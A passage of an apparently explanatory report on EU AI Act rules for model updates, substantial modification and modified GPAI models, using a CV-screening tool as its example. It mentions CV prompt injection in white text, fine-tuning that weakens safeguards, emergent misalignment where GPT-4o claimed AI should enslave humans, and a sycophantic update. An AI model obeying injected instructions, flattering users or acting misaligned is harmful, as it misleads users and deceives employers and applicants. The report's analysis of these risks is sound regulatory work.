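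The third reading is based on the Blue Guide: a change affects compliance if it creates a new risk, or increases an existing one, that the requirements cover. This seems the most sensible of the three. It lets a vendor install, without a new assessment, a model that is better for everyone, but it still covers the swap in the worked example. That swap improved the tool's overall accuracy, but the tool now makes more wrong decisions about applicants in group B, and the high-risk requirements cover both bias and accuracy.

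Individual negative flips would not be enough to make an update a substantial modification. Nearly every update makes some cases worse, as Sheng and Lu found in all six they studied, and the Act's requirements mostly concern a system's general performance. If the new version rejects an applicant whom the old one would have invited, that alone does not show that the tool's compliance has changed.

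A vendor has to test the new model to find out which of these situations it is in. For a hiring tool, which the vendor assesses itself, that testing is already much of the work of a new assessment. The vendor then mainly has to update the documentation, check the tool against the requirements again and sign a new declaration. Whether the change is a substantial modification matters much more for a product that needs a notified body, such as software that reads scans for tumours, because the manufacturer has to pay this outside organisation and wait for its decision.

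A version swap by itself rarely changes a tool's purpose, but the new model may make new uses possible, and the vendor or a customer may adopt them. In Schnurr's main hiring example, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to assess current employees for promotion, feeding it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it, because the purpose, data and functions have all changed.

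Schnurr then varies the example so that less changes each time. The retailer might use the tool for every job it advertises, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off through a settings page that the vendor provides. In the last variant, the vendor replaces the underlying GPAI model with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Schnurr does not classify any of these variants conclusively. Schnurr thinks a shift from one use listed in Annex III to another can be assumed to be substantial, but it is unclear how far a provider can extend a system within one listed use. For example, a tool assessed for selecting shop assistants is still filtering job applications when it is used to select accountants, but the evidence behind its assessment may be of very little use for judging how well it selects accountants.

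### Harder cases

When a model provider announces a new version and a retirement date for the old one, the vendor at least has time to test. If the swap is a substantial modification, the vendor should finish the new assessment before it offers the tool with the new model. The provider's retirement date then becomes the vendor's compliance deadline. A vendor that finds the problem with group B two weeks before that date may have to switch to a different model or suspend the product.

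An unannounced update gives the vendor no time to assess the change before it takes effect. Suppose the vendor's tool calls a general model name rather than a pinned version, and the provider changes the model behind that name. If the change increases the tool's errors for group B, the tool undergoes a substantial modification when the model changes, whether or not the vendor knows, because the definition depends on the effect of the change. The vendor might discover this weeks later through monitoring, or never. In the meantime, employers would be using a tool that needed a new assessment and did not have one. Vendors of high-risk systems therefore have a strong reason to use pinned versions.

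A safety patch is usually easier to classify. Suppose some applicants hide an instruction in white text on their CVs, telling the model to give them the top score, and the model provider trains the model to ignore such instructions. The patch reduces a risk, so under the Blue Guide's approach it would count as maintenance. It would be bad if vendors delayed a fix like this for fear of a new assessment. But the retraining may also change how the model treats ordinary text. The new model might, for example, discount every CV that contains an imperative sentence. The vendor has to judge the patch by everything it changes in the tool, whatever its purpose.

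Whether a tightened safety filter substantially modifies a high-risk system may depend on the rest of the vendor's software. Suppose the model starts refusing to score the CVs of applicants for security jobs. If a tool passes unscored CVs to a recruiter, these applicants would still be assessed fairly, though more slowly, and the tool's compliance would probably be unaffected. A tool that records a missing score as zero would reject them, so the filter could substantially modify that tool.

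Small updates can also add up. Suppose the tool goes through five updates, and each lowers accuracy for group B by 0.8 percentage points. In a test with 1,000 applicants from group B, each update would result in eight fewer correct decisions, which is easy to dismiss as noise. After all five, accuracy for the group would have fallen from 90% to 86%, the same as in the single swap.

Whether a series of small updates counts as a substantial modification under the Act depends on what the vendor compares. Article 3(23) refers to "a change", in the singular, which suggests judging each update separately. But it also refers to the initial conformity assessment, which suggests comparing the current tool with the one the vendor assessed. The second reading seems better, because otherwise a vendor could avoid a new assessment by dividing a large change into small ones. However, the vendor can't run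 the original model once its provider has retired it, so the vendor must have kept the original test cases and the tool's original answers to them.

Vendors may also want to try a new model on real users before switching everyone, using an A/B test that sends some live traffic to the new version and compares the results. Schnurr points out that this could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, and that deployment could trigger a new assessment. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately allows such tests for high-risk systems, but requires a testing plan, registration, oversight by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. A vendor testing a hiring tool this way would therefore need consent from the applicants whose CVs the new model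 scores.

### When an update affects another company's system

In all of these cases, the change takes place inside the tool. The hospital example from CERRE, in which a recalibrated risk score throws off another vendor's ward alarm, is harder because the damage appears in a system that nobody has changed. The full example involves four high-risk AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment:

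| System | What it does | What it takes from the others |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery | Nothing |
| B | Suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation | Risk rating from A |
| C | Warns ward staff if a patient is deteriorating | Risk rating from A, which sets how readily the alarm sounds |
| D | Helps to allocate beds and plan discharges | Probability of deterioration from C |

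The recalibration makes system A more accurate for elderly patients, and A's initial assessment included a plan for changes of this kind, so the update is probably not a substantial modification of A. But B and C were validated with the old ratings. Suppose the old version overestimated the risk for many elderly patients, so C monitored them closely. The new version correctly gives some of them a lower rating, so C loosens its thresholds, and the alarm may sound too late for patients whom the closer monitoring had protected. System D then receives a less reliable warning and might free up a bed too early.

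System C has arguably not been modified, because Article 3(23) requires a change to the system, and its code, model and intended purpose are the same. Its inputs have changed, but every AI system's inputs change constantly. If those changes counted as modifications, a system would need a new assessment whenever its patients or applicants were different. The hospital's surgical pathway could therefore become more dangerous without any of the four vendors having to reassess anything. A change of model version in the screening tool is different, because the model is a component of that tool.

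Treating the hospital's four systems as one larger system would bring the update within the definition, but no single company has assessed the combination or could easily do so. The Act's monitoring rules seem more useful. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. The vendor of the ward alarm should therefore watch for the effects of changes in A. It would find them sooner if somebody told it about the update, but according to Schnurr, the Act largely does not specify how companies in the chain should notify each other about modifications.

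### Whether an updated system is still the same system

These cases raise an old philosophical question about when a thing that changes over time remains the same thing. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act relies on an answer to it. The conformity assessment records what the system is, monitoring checks that it stays that way, and a substantial modification legally makes it a different system.

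Ferrario adapts a theory of artefacts by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who identify an artefact by what it was designed to do and the setting in which people use it. On this view, an artefact can survive the replacement of its parts. For AI systems, Ferrario compares three things: the system's function, its "trustworthiness profile" (the requirements it has to meet, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability) and its "trustworthiness level" (a measure of how well it meets them overall). An updated system remains the same system if all three are unchanged.

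Ferrario's main example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease that mostly affects older people, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints to reduce age-related disparities, and introduces explanations of what would have changed a patient's priority. The hospital's engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. Accuracy remains stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but clinicians find that the explanations have become useless for talking to families, and many of them want a full reassessment. On Ferrario's criteria, the new constraints and explanations change the profile, and the need for retraining suggests that the level had dropped. The original system has therefore ceased to exist, unless the provider had determined these changes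 in advance and the level withstands the drop in accuracy.

One advantage of this approach is that it doesn't automatically treat the screening tool as a new system when its model is replaced. The tool's function and requirements are the same after the swap, so only the level can differ. Requiring the same level seems too strict, since a tool that improved in every respect would become a new system. Combining all the requirements into one measure can also make the test too lenient. A gain in overall accuracy could cancel out a loss for group B and leave the level unchanged, so the swap that most needs a new assessment might not get one. A regulator could use Ferrario's idea of a documented profile and compare each requirement separately. Ferrario presents the framework as a conceptual aid for audits and doesn't claim that it is a tested compliance procedure.

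Ferrario also asks when two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. Suppose one employer uses the tool with the old model and another uses it with the new one. If the vendor tests only the second employer's version, it is unclear whether the results can serve as evidence about the first employer's version. Ferrario argues that the Act has no criterion of its own for such cases and mostly leaves them to sector-specific laws and standards. No sector-specific product law covers hiring tools.

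### Drawing a clearer line

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the rules on substantial modification. The AI Office was still preparing them in June 2026, and they do not seem to have appeared by early December. Until they do, vendors can look at how regulators handle software updates under other laws.

The closest parallel is the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for hardware and software products. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). That is nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems start to apply. A vendor whose software falls under both laws would have to apply both laws' tests for substantial modification to the same update.

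| | A change is substantial if it ... | Does it matter whether the company foresaw it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the assessed purpose | Yes, a foreseen or planned change is exempt |
| Blue Guide | alters performance, purpose or type, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk | Yes, the initial risk assessment must not have foreseen the change |
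| Cyber Resilience Act | affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or modifies the assessed purpose | Not in the definition, but the draft guidance considers it |

The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of substantial modification nearly matches the AI Act's but lacks the words "not foreseen or planned". The Commission's draft guidance from March 2026 partly filled this gap. Schnurr reports that, under the guidance, the question was whether a software update introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors included whether the update opens new ways to attack the product, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. According to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission stressed that companies have to decide case by case.

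The final, non-binding guidance followed on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, it covers substantial modification and contains flowcharts and 67 practical examples across all its topics. The draft is useful mainly as evidence of how the Commission thinks. Although the definition there also contains the word "affects", the Commission concentrated on new and increased risks. If the AI Office does the same, a change that only improves a system will not be a substantial modification.

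The medical-device guidance, MDCG 2020-3, is more mechanical. It comes from a group of EU and national regulators and gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes, with a flowchart for deciding between them. Manufacturers can use a flowchart without a lawyer, which matters when software changes every few weeks. But the guidance is meant for deciding whether older devices can stay on the market under certificates from before the current Medical Device Regulation, which they can no longer do after a significant change in design or intended purpose. In that respect it is closer to the AI Act's rule for systems already on sale than to Article 3(23).

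Schnurr suggests that the AI Office combine these methods. Its guidelines could name three signs that a change affects compliance:

- New functions create new risks or increase existing ones.
- The system's performance at its task changes significantly.
- Other required qualities, such as freedom from bias, robustness or interpretability, change significantly.

They could add numerical thresholds where feasible, and lists of changes that do and do not qualify. Schnurr would also have them distinguish between changes to the model, to the surrounding system (for example its tools or system prompt), to safeguards such as filters, and to the organisation, such as who oversees the system. This would help vendors notice changes they might not otherwise think of as modifications. For example, rewriting a system prompt takes minutes and involves no training, but it could change the ranking of every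 applicant.

The guidelines would have to set a threshold for "significantly", a word that Article 3(23) does not contain. For a hiring tool, a fall of four percentage points for one group might count as significant, while a fall of half a point might not. A useful threshold would have to apply to each group separately, because a threshold for overall accuracy would miss the swap in the worked example.

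Schnurr is mainly concerned that a broad interpretation would discourage companies from improving their systems. If every update led to a new assessment, a vendor might keep a model with known flaws to avoid the trouble of replacing it. Schnurr therefore wants the definition to generally exclude routine updates. To catch small updates that together amount to a substantial modification, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require periodic reassessments, an option to be weighed against its cost.

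The concern is reasonable, and strongest for medical software and other products that need a notified body. It is weaker for hiring tools, whose vendors do their own assessments and should be testing new models anyway. Vendors that use commercial models also cannot keep an old version indefinitely, because its developer will retire it. Periodic reassessment seems especially worthwhile for hiring tools. A vendor could run the same test applications every year and compare the results with those from the original assessment. This would reveal the gradual decline for group B that no single update had made obvious.

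CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. CERRE also discussed the draft with regulators, EU institutions and civil society organisations, and the conclusions are Schnurr's own. But companies that build or use AI benefit from a high threshold for reassessment, and people who apply for jobs through a screening tool had no comparable role in the project.

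### Systems already on the market

A version swap can have a larger effect on a tool that has never had a conformity assessment. Under the amended Article 111(2), a tool already on sale before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly.

According to Recital 39 of the 2026 Omnibus, this grace period applies to a "type and model" of AI system, where "model" has its ordinary commercial sense, as in a model of car. If the provider lawfully placed at least one unit on the market before the date, it can keep supplying units of the same type and model without additional certification, as long as the design stays unchanged. A vendor that sold its screening tool to one employer in November 2027 could therefore sell the same tool to hundreds more in 2029. After a significant change to the design, the provider must comply fully with the rules for high-risk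 systems, including the conformity assessment. If swapping the model counted as such a change, this vendor would have no earlier test results or documentation under the Act to reuse, so the swap could be much more expensive than for a vendor that had already assessed its tool.

Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This helps, but the definition of a substantial modification refers to what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment, and a system in the grace period has not had one. Its vendor therefore cannot argue that it planned the model swap in that assessment, and there is no established compliance for the swap to affect. The obvious substitute is to compare the changed tool with the tool as it was on 2 December 2027. A vendor that wants to rely on the grace period would be wise to record the model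 version, the instructions, the cut-off and a full set of test results from around that date.

The choice of model is probably the most important design decision in a tool like this, so a new model changes the design even if the software, the instructions and the recruiter's screen stay the same. The better question is whether the change is significant. A vendor that has always called a general model name could still argue that its design was to use whichever version is current, so an update doesn't change the design. A regulator would probably reject this argument, because it would let the grace period last forever, even if the tool became unrecognisable.

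Like Article 3(23), Article 111(2) does not require the vendor to have chosen the change. A model provider that retires an old version can therefore end the grace period for every tool built on that version. Commercial models stay available for roughly a year, so a tool built on a pinned version in late 2027 might need a new model by the end of 2028. A vendor that runs an openly available model on its own servers could keep the same version for much longer, and the rule gives it a reason to do so even if newer models are fairer.

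Some vendors may try to keep the grace period for existing customers by offering two versions, the old tool with the old model and a new one that has been through a conformity assessment. The old tool could then remain in the grace period if it is still the same type and model as the one on sale in 2027. If the vendor has fixed bugs, adjusted prompts and patched the software since then, a regulator may ask whether these changes together significantly change the design.

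## When a modified model counts as a new model

Switching to a different version of the model can legally make the screening tool a new system even if the model itself doesn't count as new. Whether the model counts as new matters because a new model needs a provider, which takes on the duties in Article 53.

The AI Act gives little guidance on when a modified model counts as a new one. Under Recital 97, companies may modify or fine-tune models into new models, but the recital doesn't specify how large the change has to be. The Act's definition of substantial modification doesn't help much either, because it covers only AI systems and depends partly on their intended purpose. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that GPAI models have no intended purpose.

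The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, dated 18 July 2025, set out when a modified model counts as a new model. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They treat the original provider very differently from others who modify the model.

### Changes by the original provider

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, which gives the model its general abilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do, belongs to the same lifecycle. A provider can therefore fine-tune, compress or retrain its model after release without creating a new one, as long as it does not start a new pre-training run.

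The European Commission's draft had a stricter rule, under which a provider's changes to its own model could create a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). In an FAQ for companies, the Commission explains that developers constantly make small changes to released models, and sometimes make larger ones and market the result under a new name. It is hard to say which changes should matter, so for now the Commission treats every version from the same pre-training run by the same provider as one model.

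Product names are therefore a poor guide, since versions with different names may legally be the same model and a version with a nearly identical name may be a new one. The vendor of the screening tool often can't tell whether a release is a new model, because developers rarely disclose whether it comes from a fresh pre-training run. The Commission concedes that deciding may require technical details that are not public. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic is easier to classify. OpenAI changed the model's post-training, so GPT-4o legally remained the same model.

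It is less clear how far the rule extends to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it interprets "model" broadly. The smaller model might therefore count as the same model as the larger one, even if the two would rank the same applicants quite differently.

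Even when a modified version counts as the same model, the provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle, including the information for companies that build on it. However, providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since later versions from the same pre-training run are the same model, the Commission accepts that this transition period may still apply to a version released today. The provider could therefore not yet owe any Article 53 documentation to a vendor that adopts a new version in early 2027.

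### Changes by other companies

A downstream modifier is anyone other than the original provider who changes a GPAI model, such as a vendor that fine-tunes an openly available model on past job applications. Under the guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

To make this easier to apply, the Commission added an indicative test based on compute, the amount of calculation used in training. If a modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, the Commission expects the change to be significant. Because the test is only indicative, exceptions are possible in both directions. But on its page of questions about the guidelines, the Commission states more definitely that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically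 when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that uses much less than that can be fairly confident that its modification does not make it a model provider.

Many developers let customers fine-tune models through an API, which can make it unclear who modified the model. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the model on its own servers and keeps the resulting parameters. The guidelines leave the question to case-by-case assessment but suggest that control over the parameters may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, the customer cannot become the model provider, and the fine-tuned version is another stage in the original model's lifecycle.

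Changes that leave a model's parameters alone usually don't make it a new model. Pacchiardi and colleagues class better prompts, tools and methods of choosing the model's output as system-level techniques that do not directly modify the model. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' proposed definition, so the vendor could rewrite all of its scoring instructions and still be using the same model.

### Calculating the one-third threshold

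Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For many large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process each token and the four more needed to work out how to adjust the parameters. If the model trains on the same text three times, each token counts three times.

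Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for that model is a third of this, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning the model on 1 billion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is one five-thousandth of the threshold.

The vendor's own data would probably be smaller still. If the vendor fine-tuned the model once on 100,000 past applications of 2,000 tokens each, it would use 200 million tokens, or 1/25,000 of the threshold. It would need 2.5 billion such applications to reach the threshold.

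| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning on a large specialist dataset | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 |
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 applications | 200 million | 8.4 × 10^19 |

When a company fine-tunes the whole model, the number of parameters cancels out, so the test amounts to comparing token counts. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat modifiers of small and large models alike.

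A company can also calculate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one worked example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a maximum speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it. On those assumptions, fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens would take about 240 chip-hours, and reaching the threshold would take about 1.2 million. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the fine-tuning would cost about $500 and reaching the threshold would cost about $2.4 million.

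**Fallback values.** A modifier may not know how much compute the original training took. If nobody has told it and it cannot estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes one of two fixed thresholds:

- a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk
- a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it does not

The fallbacks are based on the compute level above which the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk, and the level above which the Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose. The second fallback can be much stricter than the normal test. If the 70-billion-parameter model has no systemic risk, a modifier that knew its original training compute could train it on 5 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, while one that had to use the fallback would reach it after about 79 billion.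 That is still far more text than the vendor has, but a company planning extensive retraining has good reason to find out the original figure.

The first fallback, which applies to models with systemic risk, will change if the Commission changes the compute threshold of 10^25. The Commission planned to review the threshold in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on a press report about an internal note.

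The guidelines do not explain whether a company has to add up the compute from successive rounds of fine-tuning. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total in case this is required. A vendor that fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens every month would take more than 400 years to reach the threshold, so the question matters more for companies that repeatedly retrain somebody else's model on a large scale.

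### Duties above and below the threshold

Following Recital 109, the Commission requires a modifier that becomes a model provider to document only its modification, not the whole model. The modifier's copyright policy and public summary likewise need to cover only the data it used for the modification. If the modifier is based outside the EU, it must also appoint an EU representative. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of compliance professionals, describes these duties as manageable because companies often need most of the documentation anyway.

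The modifier has much heavier duties if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55 as well as Article 53.

Endal and colleagues also describe an odd result of the transition rules. A company that now makes significant modifications to an older model might have to comply immediately, while the original provider has until August 2027. The company would then have to document its changes to a model that might not have documentation yet.

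Below the threshold, it is unclear who has to document the modification. The modifier has no duties as a model provider, and Orrick concludes that responsibility seems to remain with the original provider. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider about their changes. If a vendor fine-tunes an openly available model on its own servers, the original provider will probably never find out, and the model's official documentation will describe a version that the vendor no longer uses.

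### Small changes with large effects

The threshold is based on the assumption that more compute means a more significant change. This is fairly plausible for general abilities, because teaching a model a new language or a large body of knowledge takes a lot of data. But experiments have shown that very small amounts of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves across many subjects.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published one of the first prominent studies of how fine-tuning affects a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, of the kind companies used to make models more helpful, then tested them with harmful requests. After training on one such collection, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with nearly a third of the requests, up from about one in twenty. The Llama model went from almost none to about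 one in six. The researchers were not trying to weaken the models' safeguards in this part of the study. Both models are now obsolete, and the figures are weak evidence of how much a current model would change.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, it did this about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model did it less often on a broader set. The effect disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a security class. It seems to have depended more on what the training data implied about the assistant's intentions than on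 the code.

Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples would have taken about 1/800,000 of the compute at the threshold, even if each example had contained 1,000 tokens.

Other researchers soon reproduced the effect with data closer to high-risk uses. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Some of the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found the same effect that year when they trained models on incorrect advice about subjects including health and law. They largely reversed it by training the model on a few hundred good examples, so a small amount of compute can repair a model as well as damage it.

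The experiments on emergent misalignment used deliberately bad data, so they don't show that a hospital would get the same result by fine-tuning a model on accurate medical notes. Cisco's 2025 *State of AI Security* report covers real specialist models, which other developers had adapted from a small Llama 2 model for biomedicine, finance and law. In tests, they were about three times as likely as the original to follow instructions designed to get around their safeguards, and over 22 times as likely to produce a harmful response. Cisco sells security products for AI, and the second ratio can be large because the original model almost never produces harmful responses. Still, the result fits Qi and colleagues' findings for ordinary instruction data.

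If a hiring vendor fine-tunes a model on the past decisions of managers who tended to reject older applicants, the model may learn to do the same. The fine-tuning would take very little compute and might not change the model's general abilities.

### Alternatives to a compute test

Hacker and Holweg argue that compute alone is an inadequate test, because minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly and some modifications use no training compute, such as connecting the model to a collection of documents or giving it a new system prompt. They were criticising the draft guidelines, but the final version kept the one-third threshold.

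One proposal would keep the compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured check for serious new risks. A company would become a model provider if it crossed the threshold or found major risks from its modification. For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not normally make the company a provider, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually be harmless, while fine-tuning on data with a known bias could make the company a provider however little compute it used.

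This would catch many of the cases that the compute test misses. But each company would have to judge its own modification, and a company that does not expect its fine-tuning to cause harm may not check for it carefully. Emergent misalignment is especially hard to predict. Before 2025, few people reviewing a dataset of flawed code would have thought it likely that a model fine-tuned on it would claim that AI should enslave humans.

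Pacchiardi and colleagues look instead at how much the model's behaviour has changed, and compare two ways of measuring this. The first gives both versions scores for broad abilities, such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and adds up the differences. If one score rises from 5 to 6, another falls from 4 to 3.5 and the rest stay the same, the total change is 1.5. The second compares the two versions' answers to individual questions and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

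similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A result of 1 means the versions always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than two independent models with the same accuracies would. In the earlier example, a swap raised the tool's accuracy from 90% to 92%, and the two versions made the same decision on 9,200 of 10,000 applications, an observed agreement of 0.92. Independent versions would both be right on 0.90 × 0.92 of the applications and both wrong on 0.10 × 0.08, for an expected agreement of 0.836. The similarity is therefore (0.92 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.51, which is only about halfway between independent and identical.

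Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method for deciding whether a model is new, because GPAI models are defined by their broad abilities. That makes sense, but the method could miss the changes that matter most in the fine-tuning experiments, because a model can become more willing to give harmful answers while its abilities stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this and suggest also measuring a model's tendencies, but leave the details to future work. They also leave policymakers to decide how large a change must be for a model to count as new.

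The Joint Research Centre's study does not reject compute as a substitute for measuring behaviour, but it calls for experiments to establish how well compute works for each type of modification. Compute is clearly a poor guide for some modifications. Compressing a model can make it less capable without any further training, and removing an ability is generally much easier than adding one. The study was published in October 2025, three months after the guidelines, but the wider research project had informed them, according to the European Commission (2025).

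The main advantage of the compute test is that companies can apply it before they start modifying a model. A vendor needs only the number of tokens to do the calculation, whereas measuring behaviour requires a large set of tests and a decision about which changes count. Behavioural tests may also give unstable results. Kathleen Fraser and colleagues reported in 2025 that scores on a safety benchmark varied surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A company's result could therefore switch from pass to fail without a meaningful change to the model.

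A high threshold also protects small companies from duties that would do little good. If any fine-tuning of a model with systemic risk made a company its provider, a vendor of CV-ranking software might have to assess whether its model could help with large-scale cyberattacks. That would be expensive and would not make the ranking fairer. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge a similar limit in their example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves outdated manuals. They conclude that the problem lies in the system and that the rules for models are the wrong remedy.

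This argument is strong for high-risk systems, whose providers have to test the whole system anyway, but weaker for uses outside the high-risk list. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a model that becomes discriminatory in housing or car insurance after a company fine-tunes it on skewed data. They regard neither use as high-risk, so if the company stays below the compute threshold, it has neither a model provider's duties nor those of a high-risk system provider. Even for hiring tools, the system-level duties do not start until December 2027.

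### Fine-tuning for a high-risk use

Fine-tuning a model for a high-risk use does not always make a company a GPAI model provider, although it is often said to. This claim probably comes from Recital 109, which limits a provider's obligations "in the case of a modification or fine-tuning" and can sound as if everyone who fine-tunes a model has such obligations. Hacker and Holweg also suggest that companies err on the side of caution if they fine-tune a model significantly.

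But the claim is mistaken because the rules for models are separate from the rules for systems. A high-risk purpose can make a company the provider of a high-risk system, but it doesn't affect whether the company has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg themselves conclude that a company that customises ChatGPT to evaluate CVs would probably become a high-risk system provider but not a model provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, similarly concludes that a company provides only the system if it modestly fine-tunes a model for a chatbot and sells the chatbot under its own brand.

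A company could still count as a model's provider if it puts its own name on the model. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company offering "PromptCompany-GPT" should count as the provider, by analogy with the rule on rebranding high-risk systems. Orrick also sees a risk for companies that market a modified model under their own name. The screening tool's vendor can reduce this risk by branding only the tool and making clear whose model it uses.

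### Four combinations

The tests for models and systems are separate, so a change can produce a new model, a substantially modified system, both or neither. In the following examples, the vendor has already assessed its tool under the high-risk rules.

| | No substantial modification of the tool | Substantial modification of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Same model** | The vendor fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens to make its explanations clearer. Tests find no new or increased risks. | The model provider updates its model's post-training. The tool's accuracy for group B falls from 90% to 86%. |
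| **New model** | The vendor switches to a heavily retrained model. It planned the switch in its initial assessment, and the results stay within the limits it set. | The vendor switches to the same retrained model without having planned for it, and the tool makes more errors about group B. |

The retrained model in the bottom row could come from a company that trains the 70-billion-parameter model on another 6 trillion tokens of text in European languages. This takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the company becomes the provider of a new model. Whether the vendor needs a new conformity assessment still depends on how the model changes the tool and which changes the vendor planned for.

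The top right example is the most awkward for the vendor. The model is legally the same, so its provider only has to keep the documentation up to date and can correctly tell customers that it has not released a new model. But the vendor still needs a new conformity assessment.

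## Changes to models with systemic risk

When a provider updates a model with systemic risk, it must keep the documentation current and consider whether the update has made the model more dangerous. The provider may also have to complete a full risk assessment before releasing the new version. This applies even if the update does not create a new model.

### The risks that providers must assess

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced GPAI models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the models.

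Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, according to the article's text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Independent experts drafted the current Code of Practice for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the Commission.

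The Code's rules on systemic risk are in a separate chapter, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps people carry out attacks with such weapons, or contributes to accidents.
- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
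- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to non-discrimination. If thousands of employers used the same biased model to screen applicants, its provider could in principle treat this as a systemic risk. But the risk would have to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Much simpler software can also discriminate against applicants, so a provider that left hiring out of its assessment would have a reasonable defence.

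### When a change requires a new assessment

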